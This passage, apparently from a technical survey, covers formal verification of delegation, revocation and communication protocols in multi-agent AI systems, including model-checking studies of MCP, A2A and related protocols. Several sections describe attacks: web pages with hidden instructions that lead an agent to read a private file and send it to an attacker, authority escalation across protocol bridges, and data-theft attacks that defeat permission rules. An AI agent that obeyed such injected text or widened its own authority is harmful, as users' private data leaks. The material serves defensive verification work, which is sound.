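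Abdulla and colleagues tried the method on 15 examples and proved 14 of them safe for every size. Twelve needed a window of only one or two, and the slowest took 15 seconds. The exception, a model of a manufacturing system, would have needed a window of at least 20. The examples were mostly standard protocols, not permission systems, so the results do not show how often a small window would be enough for agent designs. In principle, the method always succeeds on a safe design if extra agents never prevent a step. This guarantee does not cover rules that require all other agents to be in certain states, although the method worked easily on Burns' protocol, which has such rules.

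Software usually checks a guard such as "no other agent is sending" by looking at the agents one at a time, and an agent may start sending just after the software has looked at it. Abdulla and colleagues extend the method to such checks, so a designer need not assume that they happen instantly.

The missing views in the Burns example amount to the rule that no process at place 6 has a process at place 5 or 6 anywhere to its right. This rule is an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Only two kinds of step could break it. A process may enter place 5 only if all processes to its left are at places 1 to 3, so none of them is at 6. A process may move from 5 to 6 only if all processes to its right are at places 1 to 3, and no process to its left is at 6 because the rule held before the step. This proves the rule for any number of processes.

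For invariants, finding a finite set of instances that adequately summarises a whole family is equivalent to finding an inductive invariant that covers every size. The cutoff method is also complete for these properties, so a suitable summary exists whenever the design is safe at every size. No algorithm can always find that summary, but a designer's failure to find one is not due to a limitation of the method itself.

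### Checking one step from any state

A designer who can write down a suitable invariant may be able to prove it for every size with a small check and no cutoff theorem. The check takes one step from every state that satisfies the invariant, including states the system can't reach, instead of following many steps from a starting state. If the starting states satisfy the invariant and no single step breaks it, it holds after any number of steps.

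A result from logic limits how many objects this check needs. It applies to statements of the form "there exist k things such that, for all things, ...", where the rest uses only relations such as "x descends from y" and no functions. Logicians call these statements the Bernays–Schönfinkel class. If such a statement can be true at all, it can be true with at most max(1, k) things. In any situation where it is true, we can delete everything except those k things and it stays true, because the facts about them do not change and whatever was true of all things is still true of the ones that remain. The 1 covers the case where k is 0, since logicians usually assume that at least one thing exists.

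Revocation is a useful example. Suppose a model has any number of grants and records which are live and which descend from which. It has two kinds of step:

- Delegate: from a live grant g, create a live grant h using an unused record. Record that h descends from g and from everything that g descends from.
- Revoke: end a grant g and every grant that descends from it.

The invariant has two parts:

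- If x descends from y and x is live, then y is live.
- If x descends from y and y descends from z, then x descends from z.

The induction step fails if a state that satisfies both parts of the invariant can lead in one step to a state that violates either part. Delegation involves two grants, and a violation involves at most three, so k is at most five. Everything else in the description applies to all grants and uses no functions. So if any step can break the invariant in a system with a million grants, some step can break it in a system with at most five.

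Five grants allow 2^5 patterns of live grants and 2^25 patterns of descent, or about a billion combinations before the invariant rules most of them out. Alloy's solver is well suited to this kind of search. If it finds no failure, the invariant holds for any number of grants and steps. An ordinary search from the starting state with five grants would look similar but would prove the invariant only for five grants.

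Deliberately breaking the model is still worthwhile. If revocation ended g but not its descendants, two grants would be enough to expose the mistake.

The check can also fail when the design is correct. Suppose the designer leaves out the second part of the invariant. The solver may then choose a state in which x descends from y, and y from g, but the record does not list g as an ancestor of x. Revoking g ends y but leaves x live, which violates the first part. No real run produces this incomplete record, because delegation always copies the full list of ancestors. The designer must therefore decide whether each reported failure is a real fault or a sign that the invariant needs another condition. Finding the right conditions is usually the hardest part of the work.

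The restriction on functions also matters. A requirement such as "every live grant has a reviewer who approved it" has the form "for every grant there exists a reviewer", which works like a function from grants to reviewers. Deleting a reviewer could make the requirement false, so the argument for a small model fails. Some statements of this form can be true only if there are infinitely many things. For example, if every grant descends from another, none descends from itself, and the second part of the invariant holds, the chain of ancestors never ends.

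Designers can often avoid the problem by recording a fact when it becomes true. If the model marks a grant as approved when a reviewer approves it, the requirement becomes "every live grant is marked as approved". This requirement applies to each grant separately, and the small model no longer has to include the reviewer.

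## Checking delegation chains

The single-step method works well for narrowing because the rule compares only two grants at a time. A short proof covers chains of any length, so a large search adds little. Revocation is harder to check because its faults depend on the order of events and on how grants connect. Small exhaustive checks are most useful for revocation, since several serious faults can occur with only three or four participants.

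### Narrowing

Narrowing holds along a whole chain because the subset relation is transitive. Number the grants g₀, g₁, …, gₙ, starting with the user's. If the system issues each grant only after confirming that it permits no more than the one before, then

A(gₙ) ⊆ A(gₙ₋₁) ⊆ … ⊆ A(g₀).

If the issuing rule compares actions one at a time, checking it on four cases is enough for any number of actions. Narrowing fails when some action belongs to the new grant but not to its parent, so a failure involves two grants and one action. That action can be in both grants, in neither, only in the parent, or only in the new grant, and the rule has to reject the last case.

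Patil checked SentinelAgent with the search of 2.7 million states described earlier and a smaller one of 368,509, and neither found a violation. Patil says that the six properties checked, including narrowing, hold "by construction", and compares them to the guarantees of a programming language, which depend on a correct compiler. For narrowing, a large search could still reveal a second way to change a grant's authority, such as an update step that skips the comparison, but a much smaller model would reveal that too. The state counts therefore give little assurance about narrowing. They also give little about the other properties, because Patil does not state how many agents or how long a chain either configuration allows.

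*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proves narrowing for a richer kind of grant, which lists permitted resources, types of action and classes of data, along with forbidden combinations of actions. A delegated grant keeps only the permissions shared by the parent grant and the new agent's role, and all the prohibitions from both. Muruaga extends the induction to a limit on how much damage an agent can do, but for this each agent must also inherit the amount its parent has already used. If the limit is 0.5 and the planner has used 0.4, the planner can no longer touch a resource rated 0.3, but a worker whose count restarted at zero could, so checking two agents is enough to expose this mistake.

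Muruaga also ran 99 test scenarios with chains of two to eight links, and all gave the expected result. These results are evidence that the code follows the design, which the proof already covers for chains of any length.

The induction assumes that the contents of a grant keep their meaning. In SentinelAgent, each grant carries a list of the output types an agent may return. Existing grants keep their old list until they expire, while new grants carry the latest one. If the list gains a type after the planner receives its grant, a worker's later grant could permit output that the planner's does not, even though both name the same authority. A model could show this with two grants and one update, provided it allows the list to change.

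### Issuing a grant during a revocation

The earlier race between delegation and revocation can arise in any system that checks a parent grant and then writes the new one, as SentinelAgent's service does when it signs a grant. If the service can process a revocation between those steps, it marks every existing descendant as revoked but misses the new grant. The fault needs three participants besides the service: the user, the planner and the worker.

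The fault cannot occur if the service handles each request as one indivisible operation. A model that represents issuing as a single step has this assumption built in. Splitting the step in two will reveal the race, which stays hidden in the single-step model however many agents are added.

A second defence is to check for revocation when an agent acts. SentinelAgent treats sending data outside the organisation as high-risk, so the service must authorise every message, and it refuses if the chain has been revoked. Whether this stops the stray grant depends on how far up the chain the service looks. Suppose the worker goes on to delegate to a helper, and the service, before issuing the helper's grant, checks only that the worker's own grant is unmarked:

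| What the service checks when an agent acts | User, planner and worker | The same three and a helper |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own grant | Worker can act after revocation | Worker and helper can act |
| The agent's grant and its parent | No fault | Helper can act |
| Every grant back to the user | No fault | No fault |

In the second row, the worker cannot act because its parent grant is marked. The helper's parent grant is the worker's stray grant, which nobody marked, so the helper passes the check. Checking a model with three participants would not reveal this fault, which appears when a fourth is added. Checking the whole chain need not be slow. In one of Patil's tests, tracing a chain of 33 grants back to its origin took 0.03 milliseconds.

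Some systems deliberately allow a delay before a revocation takes effect. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes the System R database, where a user who passes the permission check can continue until the current transaction ends, even if someone revokes the permission in the meantime. For medium-risk actions, SentinelAgent's agents check for revocations at regular intervals and can act until the next check. For such systems, the invariant has to state how much activity after a revocation is acceptable.

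A limit on the number of actions is easier to check than a limit on time. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes Parakhin's proposal that agents renew their authority after a fixed number of operations. An agent that performs 100 operations a second could perform 6,000 in the minute before a time-limited grant expires, but a limit of 50 operations would stop it at 50 regardless of its speed. A model of an operation limit needs only a counter, and the designer can reduce the limit to two. A model of a time limit also has to represent how fast agents work.

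### An agent with two sources of authority

Delegation does not always form a simple chain. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish an orchestrator that delegates to its sub-agents from peers of equal standing, and note that agents may also delegate to each other. An agent can then hold the same permission from several others. A system that keeps one combined record for each agent can go wrong as follows:

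1. The user authorises planners A and B to read files and send mail.
2. Planner A grants both permissions to the worker.
3. Planner B grants the worker permission to send mail. The system adds this to the worker's record and replaces A with B as the source.
4. The user revokes A's grant. The system looks for records whose source is A and finds none.

The worker can still read files, although only A ever gave it that permission. The fault requires four participants, or three if the user can authorise the worker directly in place of B. An invariant that compares the worker's record with its listed source would miss the fault, because B may also read files.

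A system that kept A as the source would make the opposite mistake by deleting the whole record. The worker could then no longer send mail, even though B's grant is still live. No invariant about unauthorised actions can detect this, so the designer also needs to require that a permission remains as long as it has a surviving source.

If each agent in the model can have only one parent, neither fault can appear, however many agents the model includes. Limiting each grant to one parent is less restrictive, because two separate grants can still reach the same agent. Each grant in SentinelAgent has one parent, but a model of the system would still need to let two chains meet at one agent.

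Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, show how much a system must remember to handle revocation correctly. Two histories can leave every agent with the same permissions now but require opposite decisions after the same revocation. In one, the worker depends on the planner. In the other, it also has a grant directly from the user. With five agents below the user and one permission, the number of situations that a system must tell apart depends on the revocation rule:

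| Rule | Situations to distinguish |
|---|---|
| No revocation | 32 |
| Revocation removes unsupported grants, and each agent has at most one source | 2,117 |
| Revocation removes unsupported grants, and agents can have any number of sources | 27,580,982 |
| Revocation removes only the named grant and keeps the others on record | 33,554,432 |

Without revocation, the system needs to record only which of the five agents have the permission, so there are 2^5 possibilities. In the last row, it needs to record which of the 25 possible direct grants exist, so there are 2^25.

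Recording which agents can reach which others through chains of grants is not enough either. Choi and colleagues prove this by arranging the agents in a line, with each one authorising the next. Adding a shortcut, which is a direct grant from an earlier agent to a later one, does not change who can reach whom. But revoking every other grant to the later agent reveals whether the shortcut exists, because the agent can then act only if it does. Five agents have ten possible shortcuts, so at least 1,024 situations produce the same record but can behave differently later.

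Simplifying a model to store only current permissions would therefore remove the information that revocation depends on. Language models have the same problem when they work from summaries. In one of Choi and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6 judged 32 pairs of histories. When it had the full record of events, it judged both histories correctly in 30 pairs. When it had only short summaries, it got none of the pairs right, because the two summaries in each pair were identical.

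### A published revocation procedure with a small fault

The best precedent for this kind of fault comes from System R, for which Griffiths and Wade defined revocation as leaving the system as if nobody had ever made the revoked grant. They also warn of the problem described earlier, in which two participants that have authorised each other keep a permission after losing its only real source.

The solution is to record the time of every grant. When someone revokes a grant to X, the procedure finds the earliest grant of the same permission that X still holds, and cancels every grant of that permission X made before that time. It then repeats this for everyone who lost a grant. Suppose X receives permission to delete records from B at time 20 and from C at time 30, and passes it to Y at time 25. If B revokes its grant, Y loses the permission, because X passed it to Y before receiving it from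 C.

The fault lay in how the procedure handled repeated grants. If the same person granted the same permission to the same recipient twice, Griffiths and Wade kept only the earlier time. The following history, recast with agents, shows why this is a mistake:

| Time | Event | What the procedure stores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user authorises planner B | Time 1 |
| 2 | The user authorises planner A | Time 2 |
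| 3 | A authorises the worker | Time 3 |
| 4 | B authorises A | Time 4 |
| 5 | A authorises the worker again | Nothing new, because it keeps time 3 |
| 6 | The user revokes the grant to A | Cancels A's grants from before time 4 |

The worker loses its permission, but it should keep it. If the user had never authorised A, A's first grant to the worker would have failed, but its second would have succeeded because A had authority from B by then.

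Ronald Fagin showed that the original procedure could deny users permissions they should have had. In 1978 he corrected it by storing repeated grants separately, and proved that the new version was correct.

A small exhaustive check could have found this fault. With four participants, there are nine possible direct grants, since nobody grants anything to the user. Each grant can be made or revoked, so there are 18 possible operations at each step and at most 18^6, or about 34 million, six-step histories. The checker would need to compare the result of each revocation with Griffiths and Wade's definition, because this fault removes access instead of granting it.

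Even a correct procedure can surprise people who expect a different kind of revocation. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) gives an example in which D receives a permission from B at time 40, passes it to E at time 50, and receives it again from C at time 60. If B revokes its grant, Griffiths and Wade's rule cancels E's permission even though D still has the permission from C. Bertino and colleagues argue that this can be disruptive when, for example, someone loses a permission because of a promotion, and they propose a second kind of revocation that leaves derived grants in place.

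### What access-control theory proves about size

Researchers have studied since the 1970s whether permissions can spread to the wrong people. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents permissions as a table with a row for each participant and a column for each participant or file. If certain rights are present, a command performs a fixed list of operations, such as adding a right or creating a participant. The safety problem is to decide whether any sequence of commands can put a given right in a cell that did not already contain it. To get a useful answer, the designer first removes trusted participants who could pass on the right but will not.

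No algorithm can solve this problem for every system. The proof imitates a Turing machine in the same way as the row of agents, with each participant representing one cell of the tape and owning the next. Harrison and colleagues also describe one fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can solve the problem for every starting table.

The problem becomes decidable if each command performs only one operation. In that case, a shortest leak creates at most one new participant. If the system starts with s participants, o objects (including the participants) and g kinds of right, the number of steps before the leak is at most

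g(s + 1)(o + 1) + 1.

With three participants, two files and four kinds of right, this is 4 × 4 × 6 + 1 = 97. The number is this small for two reasons. First, commands can test only whether a right is present, so removing rights or participants never helps to cause a leak. Second, a command that creates a participant cannot also give it rights, so nothing distinguishes the new participant and an existing one can take its place. One new participant may still be necessary if the system starts with none.

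This bound rarely applies to agents, because a command that creates a helper and gives it authority needs at least two operations. Harrison and colleagues call single-operation systems unrealistic. They also show that the general problem becomes decidable if commands cannot create anything, though deciding it can still take impractically long. An exhaustive check can therefore settle the question for a fixed group of agents, but not for one that can grow.

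Other results cover growing systems by restricting the rules. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security*, describes the take-grant model of Jones, Lipton and Snyder, in which deciding safety takes time proportional to the size of the system. A participant with a "take" right over another can take any right the other holds, and one with a "grant" right can give the other its own rights. If all participants are active and willing to cooperate, a right can spread between any two linked by a chain of take and grant rights, in either direction. A simple graph search can find these links. The result depends on fixed rules, so it does not cover permissions that also need an approval or expire.

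In trust-management systems, participants define groups in terms of other groups, as in "anyone my reviewers recommend may send mail". A designer may want to know whether everyone who can send mail is on an approved list, whatever rules untrusted agents add. If no rule requires someone to be outside a group, two new agents that belong to exactly the same groups can be merged without changing any group's membership. With m groups, a counterexample therefore needs at most 2^m new agents. This bound is computable but often too large to check in practice, since ten groups give 1,024 agents.

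The bound can be much smaller in systems where administrators assign roles. Suppose each change depends on the recipient's current roles and on someone holding a particular administrative role. This is a case of the earlier "some other agent" guards, so the same copying argument applies. With k administrative roles, k + 1 users are enough, because the argument needs one copy for each of those roles plus the user whose access is in question. It assumes that each copy can start with the same roles as the user it follows, and it fails if a rule requires that nobody else holds some role.

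An analysis can also cover chains of every length without finding a bound. SPKI/SDSI, a certificate system from the 1990s, allows names such as "the planner's reviewer's deputy". Each certificate replaces the beginning of a name with another expression and leaves the rest alone, so the name behaves like a stack, in which only the top can change. A finite set of rules that act on a stack is a pushdown system, and algorithms can decide exactly which states it can reach, even though the stack has no maximum height. The certificates must stay fixed during the analysis, so this method does not cover a revocation that arrives while someone is issuing a certificate.

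### Where current agent designs fit

These results help most with designs whose tokens can only lose authority. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes tokens made of signed blocks. The first block sets the original authority, a spending limit, an expiry time and a maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates adds a block, and verification fails if that block widens any permission. Permissions therefore never widen along a chain, however many agents it includes. This holds even when agents create helpers for a single task, which takes the design outside the single-operation case, because no new agent can add authority to a chain.

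The limit on delegations also helps with checking. Prakash's example allows three, so a model with three delegations covers every permitted chain length. It does not cover every possible number of agents, because one agent can delegate to many others. The access-control results above do not cover spending limits or expiry times, because they do not include arithmetic or clocks. Narrowing permissions along each chain also does not stop several delegates from together overspending a shared budget.

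AIP lets an agent narrow a token without contacting the issuer. In any design with this feature, a central service may have no record of some derived tokens, so it cannot rely on a list to revoke them all. Either the system that receives a token has to check whether any grant in the chain has been revoked, or tokens have to expire quickly. Checking a model that gives the revocation step a complete list of derived tokens would not reveal this problem.

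Muruaga's design fits the theory less closely because its decisions depend on what agents have already done. It can forbid an agent from sending data outside after reading confidential files, even though it permits each action separately. Harrison and colleagues' commands cannot test that an action has not occurred. But these rules need little state. One of Muruaga's test environments has eight types of action, so there are only 2^8 = 256 possible sets of past action types. Rules about ordered sequences need to store only how much of each forbidden sequence has occurred. An exhaustive check can therefore cover sessions of any length.

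Muruaga proves that such rules prevent every forbidden outcome if the list of combinations is complete and the system decides requests one at a time. In a test with 544 data-theft attacks, the full list blocked all of them, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair. The assumption that requests are decided one at a time can fail with just two agents. If one asks to read and the other asks to send before the system has recorded either action, both requests can pass. A model should also include two sessions, because the history starts afresh in each one, and Muruaga confirms that an attack split between sessions gets through.

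The revocable delegation that Choi and colleagues study allows loops and multiple sources, so designs based on single chains don't cover it. If the set of agents is fixed, it has finitely many states, so an exhaustive search can finish. But a revocation may have to remove any number of derived grants at once, and each of Harrison and colleagues' commands can change only a fixed number of cells. The removal can be split into several commands, but other agents can then act between them, which is how the first revocation fault arose.

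Tallam also points out that an agent can combine two datasets it is allowed to read and produce a result that reveals something the user is not allowed to know. Narrowing and revocation apply to each permission separately, so checking a model that tracks only grants cannot find this kind of leak. The designer would also need to model which data went into each result.

### Participants for a delegation model

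A model with the user, two planners, a worker and a helper is large enough for all the grant and revocation faults worked through above. It does not need every possible grant between them. Seven are enough:

- from the user to each planner
- from one planner to the other
- from each planner to the worker
- from the worker to the helper
- from the worker back to one planner, to allow a loop

With two permissions, these give 2^14 = 16,384 patterns of grants. The total will be larger because the model must also record the times of grants and the stages of issuing and revoking. If the search finishes quickly, there is room to add another planner or helper.

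The designer can test this model by making the service check only one link up the chain. The checker should then find a run in which the helper acts after revocation. If it does not, the model probably issues grants in a single step or never lets the worker delegate.

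## Checking protocols between agents

Grants determine what an agent may do, but agents also need shared rules, called protocols, for finding tools, handing over tasks and editing the same documents. Small checks have exposed dozens of faults in these protocols, many at points where one protocol hands over to another. A passing check is harder to interpret, because the designer of a public protocol rarely knows how many agents will use it.

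### Five protocols under the same checks

Zheng and colleagues ran the largest set of checks. They built a framework called AgentThread and applied it to five published protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) lets agents delegate tasks to each other. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) gives agents verifiable identities. The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) manages agents' life cycles, and the Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to coding agents.

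For each protocol, they turned the requirements in the specification into steps of a TLA+ model. Where the text has two possible readings, the model includes both. An attacker in the model can hide instructions in a tool's output, exaggerate what a tool or agent is able to do, or pass on more authority than it received. The bounds are small:

| Protocol | Bounds | Invariants violated |
|---|---|---|
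| MCP | 3 sessions, 3 tools, 8 messages | 7 of 9 |
| A2A | 4 agents, 3 capabilities, 8 messages | 4 of 6 |
| ANP | 3 agents, 6 messages | 4 of 7 |
| ACP | 3 agents, 3 capabilities, 6 messages | 4 of 6 |
| Agent Client Protocol | 10 operations | 5 of 7 |

Zheng and colleagues also give a general limit of 12 operations per run. They applied 11 security checks to each of the five protocols. Of the 55 combinations, 35 produced a finding, ten passed, and ten did not apply or went unchecked. The table shows only 24 violated invariants, so some findings probably rest on a requirement missing from the specification, without a separate counterexample.

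The findings differ in seriousness. MCP's specification requires servers to sanitise what their tools return, but five malicious texts passed through the official software unchanged, which clearly breaches the standard. A2A does not limit what an agent may pass on, so an agent can delegate more than it received. This violates narrowing, a property that A2A's specification does not guarantee. In a third case, a credential remains valid after its MCP session closes, and the counterexample needs only one session and no attacker.

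Zheng and colleagues ran 80 tests on the protocols' development kits and three reference servers to see whether real software had the same problems. The tests confirmed 12 of the 35 findings. Some tests made the software reach the bad state, and others showed from the source code that nothing prevented it.

### Joining protocols in pairs

A protocol can pass its own checks and still be unsafe when combined with another. Zheng and colleagues take their main example from the security group Snyk Labs. An agent uses one MCP server to fetch web pages and another to read files. A web page contains hidden instructions to read a private file and send it to the attacker. Fetching a page, reading a file and sending data are all normal actions, so checking either server alone reveals nothing wrong.

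To look for such faults, they built eight models that each join two protocols through a bridge, the software that carries information between them. They checked 43 security obligations and found counterexamples to 30. In the model that joins MCP to A2A, a malicious tool output reaches the bridge, and the bridge causes an A2A agent to receive more authority than its grant allows. Neither protocol keeps a full record of this, because neither protocol's log covers the bridge.

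The figure of 30 out of 43 understates how badly the combinations did, because only 31 of the obligations test whether an attack can cross the bridge. The other 12 are positive controls, which check that the bridge does nothing beyond its stated rights. If all 12 controls passed, 30 of the 31 attack tests produced a counterexample. In *AgentRFC*, a related study with two of the same authors, TLC similarly found violations of 20 out of 21 invariants in five joined models.

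*AgentRFC* used two or three agents and two capabilities, and counted 33 violations in the individual protocols. *AgentThread* used larger bounds and counted 35, but the two studies cite different versions of MCP, so the larger bounds may not explain the increase.

Zheng and colleagues' eight models cover six of the ten pairs of different protocols and two of the five ways to join a protocol to itself. They did not check any combinations of three protocols, including the ten in which all three differ. They explain that triples would multiply the number of states and make it harder to tell which bridge caused a failure.

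Some faults appear only in a model that includes all three protocols. Suppose a planner reads a web page over MCP and sends a task over A2A to a coding agent, which then writes a file through the Agent Client Protocol. A model of only the first two protocols contains no files, and it may pass the check because text from the web never changes any agent's authority. If the model covers only the last two, it contains no web pages and may pass because every task starts with the user. Only a model of all three has a run in which text from a web page causes an agent to write a file.

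### Why small bounds suffice for faults but not for passes

Zheng and colleagues defend their small bounds by saying larger ones are "not needed to witness these findings". They are right about the faults they found. If one MCP session can close and leave its credential valid, the same can happen in a deployment with a thousand sessions while the other 999 stay idle. The argument requires only that extra participants can stay idle without blocking the rest.

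The remark does not apply to the 13 obligations and 11 invariants that passed, because violating one might take another agent or a longer run. Zheng and colleagues chose bounds large enough for attacks already seen in practice, so a pass mostly rules out attacks of about that size. In the mail example, reusing an old approval took 11 steps. That would roughly fit within 12 operations, but two of the joined models allow only eight. Zheng and colleagues say that their results are not proofs for unbounded systems.

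Some of the passing results may be easy to extend, depending on how many things the invariant mentions. In *AgentRFC*, the credential rule concerns one session, and the delegation rule compares what one agent gave another with what the first agent originally had. The single-step method could establish such rules for any number of participants, provided the protocol enforces them.

Other rules need rewording before a larger check is worth running. *AgentRFC* states the requirement for a complete audit trail as "the number of audit records is at least the number of messages". A system that records one message twice and another not at all satisfies this rule. The invariant should instead require a record for each message, and a check with only two messages would then find the fault.

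### Protocols with a fixed set of agents

A designer who knows exactly which agents will take part does not need to extend the result to more agents. In the TraceFix experiment by Xia and colleagues, each protocol was written for one task and names every agent involved, so the model of a seven-agent task has seven agents. Only the bounds on message queues and counters still matter.

Most of the faults that TLC found in these protocols were deadlocks, which prompted 20 of the 29 repair attempts. In six cases, a coordinating agent stopped after receiving the number of messages it expected, so it could not receive a message that a worker had to resend if a tool failed. This fault requires only one coordinator, one worker and one retry. In a seven-agent task about writing a survey paper, a fault of this kind also left three other agents waiting.

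Across 15 tasks and 270 runs, agents got stuck in 31.1% of runs with the unrepaired protocols and 14.1% with the repaired ones. Agents still got stuck after repair partly because the software let them take steps in an order that TLC had not checked.

### The Token Coherence specification, worked by hand

Parakhin's Token Coherence protocol is meant for any number of agents, and its printed specification is short enough to analyse by hand. It adapts a method that processors use to keep their copies of memory consistent. Each agent's copy of a shared document is in one of four states. An agent with a Shared copy may read it. An agent with an Exclusive copy may also change it, which makes the copy Modified. An agent with an Invalid copy must fetch the document again before using it.

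All agents start with Shared copies of version 1. They can then take four actions:

| Action | Required state of the agent's own copy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Any except Invalid | Adds one to the agent's read count |
| Upgrade | Shared | The copy becomes Exclusive and all others become Invalid |
| Write | Exclusive or Modified | The copy becomes Modified, all others become Invalid, the version number rises by one, and the agent notes the new version |
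| Fetch | Invalid | The copy becomes Shared and the agent notes the current version |

Parakhin checked about 2,400 states with three agents and found no violation of the invariants. Parakhin expects them to hold for ten agents too, but declines to claim this without a check.

The single-writer rule, which says that no two agents have Modified copies at once, needs no further check because it holds for any number of agents. It is true at the start, when no agent has a Modified copy. After that, only Write creates a Modified copy, and it makes every other copy Invalid in the same step.

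By the same argument, the counterexample mentioned earlier, which Parakhin reports after removing invalidation from Upgrade, cannot occur in the specification as printed. In its four steps (Parakhin counts three), agents A and B both upgrade, then A writes, then B writes, and both have Modified copies. But when A writes, B's copy becomes Invalid, so B cannot write. Removing invalidation from Upgrade does not affect the single-writer invariant, because Write enforces it by itself.

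The mismatch seems to arise because the printed Write differs from the paper's description of the protocol. In the description, an agent with an Exclusive copy writes locally without notifying anyone, so Upgrade has to do all the invalidating. If the printed Write followed this description, the four-step counterexample would work. The test would also be meaningful with a stronger invariant, that at most one agent has an Exclusive or Modified copy. The printed protocol satisfies this invariant for any number of agents, and the version with the broken Upgrade violates it after two steps.

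The invariant about stale copies requires each agent's read count minus the version it last noted to be at most three, but this difference does not measure staleness. If one agent reads five times before anyone does anything else, the difference is 5 − 1 = 4, which violates the invariant even though the agent's copy is up to date the whole time. The read count also never resets.

TLC should have reported this violation, but may have missed it because of a limit that the paper does not give. Read counts and version numbers can grow without bound in the printed specification, so a search that ended after about 2,400 states must have limited them. A limit of three reads per agent would hide the violation.

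Even with a corrected invariant, the printed model could not test staleness. Every change immediately makes all other copies Invalid, so any copy an agent can read is the latest version. In the real system, invalidation notices travel as messages and can arrive late. The recommended setting also delays invalidation until the writer commits its changes, a step the printed model lacks. A useful model would queue the notices and let agents keep reading until they arrive. It could then limit each agent to three reads between fetches, as long as an agent that reaches the limit can fetch again even if its copy is still marked Shared. Because this limit applies to each agent separately, the single-step method would cover any number of agents.

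The printed specification also allows A to hold a Modified copy while B holds a Shared one, although the paper defines a Modified copy as the only valid copy. This happens if A upgrades and writes and B then fetches, and the single-writer invariant does not forbid it. In the hardware version, a fetch by another processor would end the first processor's exclusive hold.

These results concern the specification as printed, and the public software has changed since. The PyPI page for *agent-coherence*, the package that implements the protocol, lists five TLA+ specifications as of version 0.9.3, each with a deliberately broken version that TLC must reject. If the main specification's broken version removes invalidation from Upgrade, either its Write action or its invariant must differ from the printed one. The page does not list bounded staleness among the checked invariants, although the phrase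 still appears in its description of how the system behaves.

### How many identical agents are enough

Parakhin checks three agents, which is enough for any invariant about the states of two agents' copies. Three is a cutoff for these invariants, meaning that if one holds with three agents, it also holds with more. The paper does not give the reason, which is that the other agents can affect the two copies only by making them Invalid. One extra agent can always do this by fetching if its own copy is Invalid, upgrading if it is Shared, and writing if it is Exclusive or Modified. The original two agents can then take the same steps as before, because whether an agent can act depends only on its own copy. Three agents can therefore reproduce anything that happens to two copies in a larger system.

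Counting the reachable combinations confirms this. After the first upgrade, exactly one agent has an Exclusive or Modified copy, and each of the others has a Shared or Invalid one. With n agents, there are therefore 1 + n × 2ⁿ reachable combinations, including the starting state.

| Agents | Combinations for all copies | Combinations for any two copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 25 | 12 |
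| 4 | 65 | 12 |
| 10 | 10,241 | 12 |

Adding a third agent allows three more combinations for a pair of copies, such as both being Invalid, and adding further agents allows no others. The table also shows that three copies have only 25 combinations, so most of Parakhin's 2,400 states differ only in their counters.

Researchers have proved more general results for hardware. In 2003, Emerson and Kahlon, whose cutoffs for guards appeared earlier, also found cutoffs for protocols in which identical processors invalidate each other's copies. Real hardware is more complicated than their model because messages can be in transit. Burckhardt, Alur and Martin address this in *Verifying Safety of a Token Coherence Implementation by Parametric Compositional Refinement* by proving that a simple, abstract version is safe and relating the detailed protocol to it. Despite its name, the protocol is unrelated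 to Parakhin's. Its tokens are permissions, and a processor needs all the tokens for a block of memory to write to it and at least one to read it. If no processor can create or copy tokens, then while one is writing to a block, no other can read or write it, however many processors there are. An agent system could protect a shared document in the same way.

For software agents, *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) gives a technique for finding a cutoff. *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio) also covers properties about what agents know, such as "the mail worker never sends a message unless it knows that the reviewer has approved it".

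These methods assume that agents come from a fixed set of roles and that all agents in a role follow the same rules. The problem is undecidable in general, so *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) covers only three classes of system, which differ in how agents interact with each other and with their environment. No single cutoff works for all systems, so the procedure calculates one for each system and may not find one. Kouvaros's doctoral thesis describes a complete procedure for agents that act in lockstep, but the general procedure for agents that act at different times is incomplete. Any cutoff it returns is correct, but it can fail to find a cutoff that exists.

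Agents that start and stop during a run need a further extension. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues) defines a model in which any number of agents can join and leave. This is closer to how people deploy agents, but agents in the same role must still follow the same rules.

Current agent protocols meet the conditions for a cutoff only in part:

| Design | What helps or prevents a cutoff | How to cover more participants |
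|---|---|---|
| Token Coherence as printed | Agents are identical and share one document | Cutoff of three for invariants about two copies |
| Credentials in MCP sessions | Closing one session need not affect another | Single-step check of one session |
| Delegation in A2A | Agents choose partners during a run | Single-step check of narrowing, once the protocol requires it |
| A chain of MCP servers | The chain can have any length and carries arbitrary text | Single-step check of a rule that each server preserves |
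| The task protocols of Xia and colleagues | Every agent has a name and fixed connections | None needed for agents, since the model includes all of them |

The single-step method is worth trying even when no cutoff theorem applies. Suppose every piece of text from the web carries a label, and each server in a chain must copy the label when it passes the text on. The invariant "text from the web has a label" can then be checked for one piece of text and one server at a time. If every server preserves it, it holds for a chain of any length. The same rule, applied at every bridge, would cover the combinations of three protocols that Zheng and colleagues left out.

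### Choosing bounds for a new protocol

These examples suggest an order of work:

1. **Describe who communicates with whom.** Note whether agents are interchangeable, whether they can choose new partners, and whether messages carry data that can grow. If the deployment has a fixed set of agents, model all of them.
2. **Try a single-step proof of each invariant.** This takes little time and can make a large search unnecessary, as it does for the single-writer rule. If the proof fails from a state the system can't reach, strengthen the invariant and try again.
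3. **Look for a cutoff for the remaining invariants.** Compare the design with the conditions of the published theorems. If none fits, try to show that one extra agent can do whatever all the others do to the agents in the invariant.
4. **Raise one bound at a time.** After each increase, record which actions have become possible, which states of two agents can now occur together, and which deliberately broken versions now fail.

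The number of new states is a poor guide for the last step, as the fourth agent in Token Coherence shows. Without the argument about the extra agent, even a count of pair combinations that stays at 12 would be only moderate evidence, because the detection rates for planted faults sometimes levelled off and then rose again.

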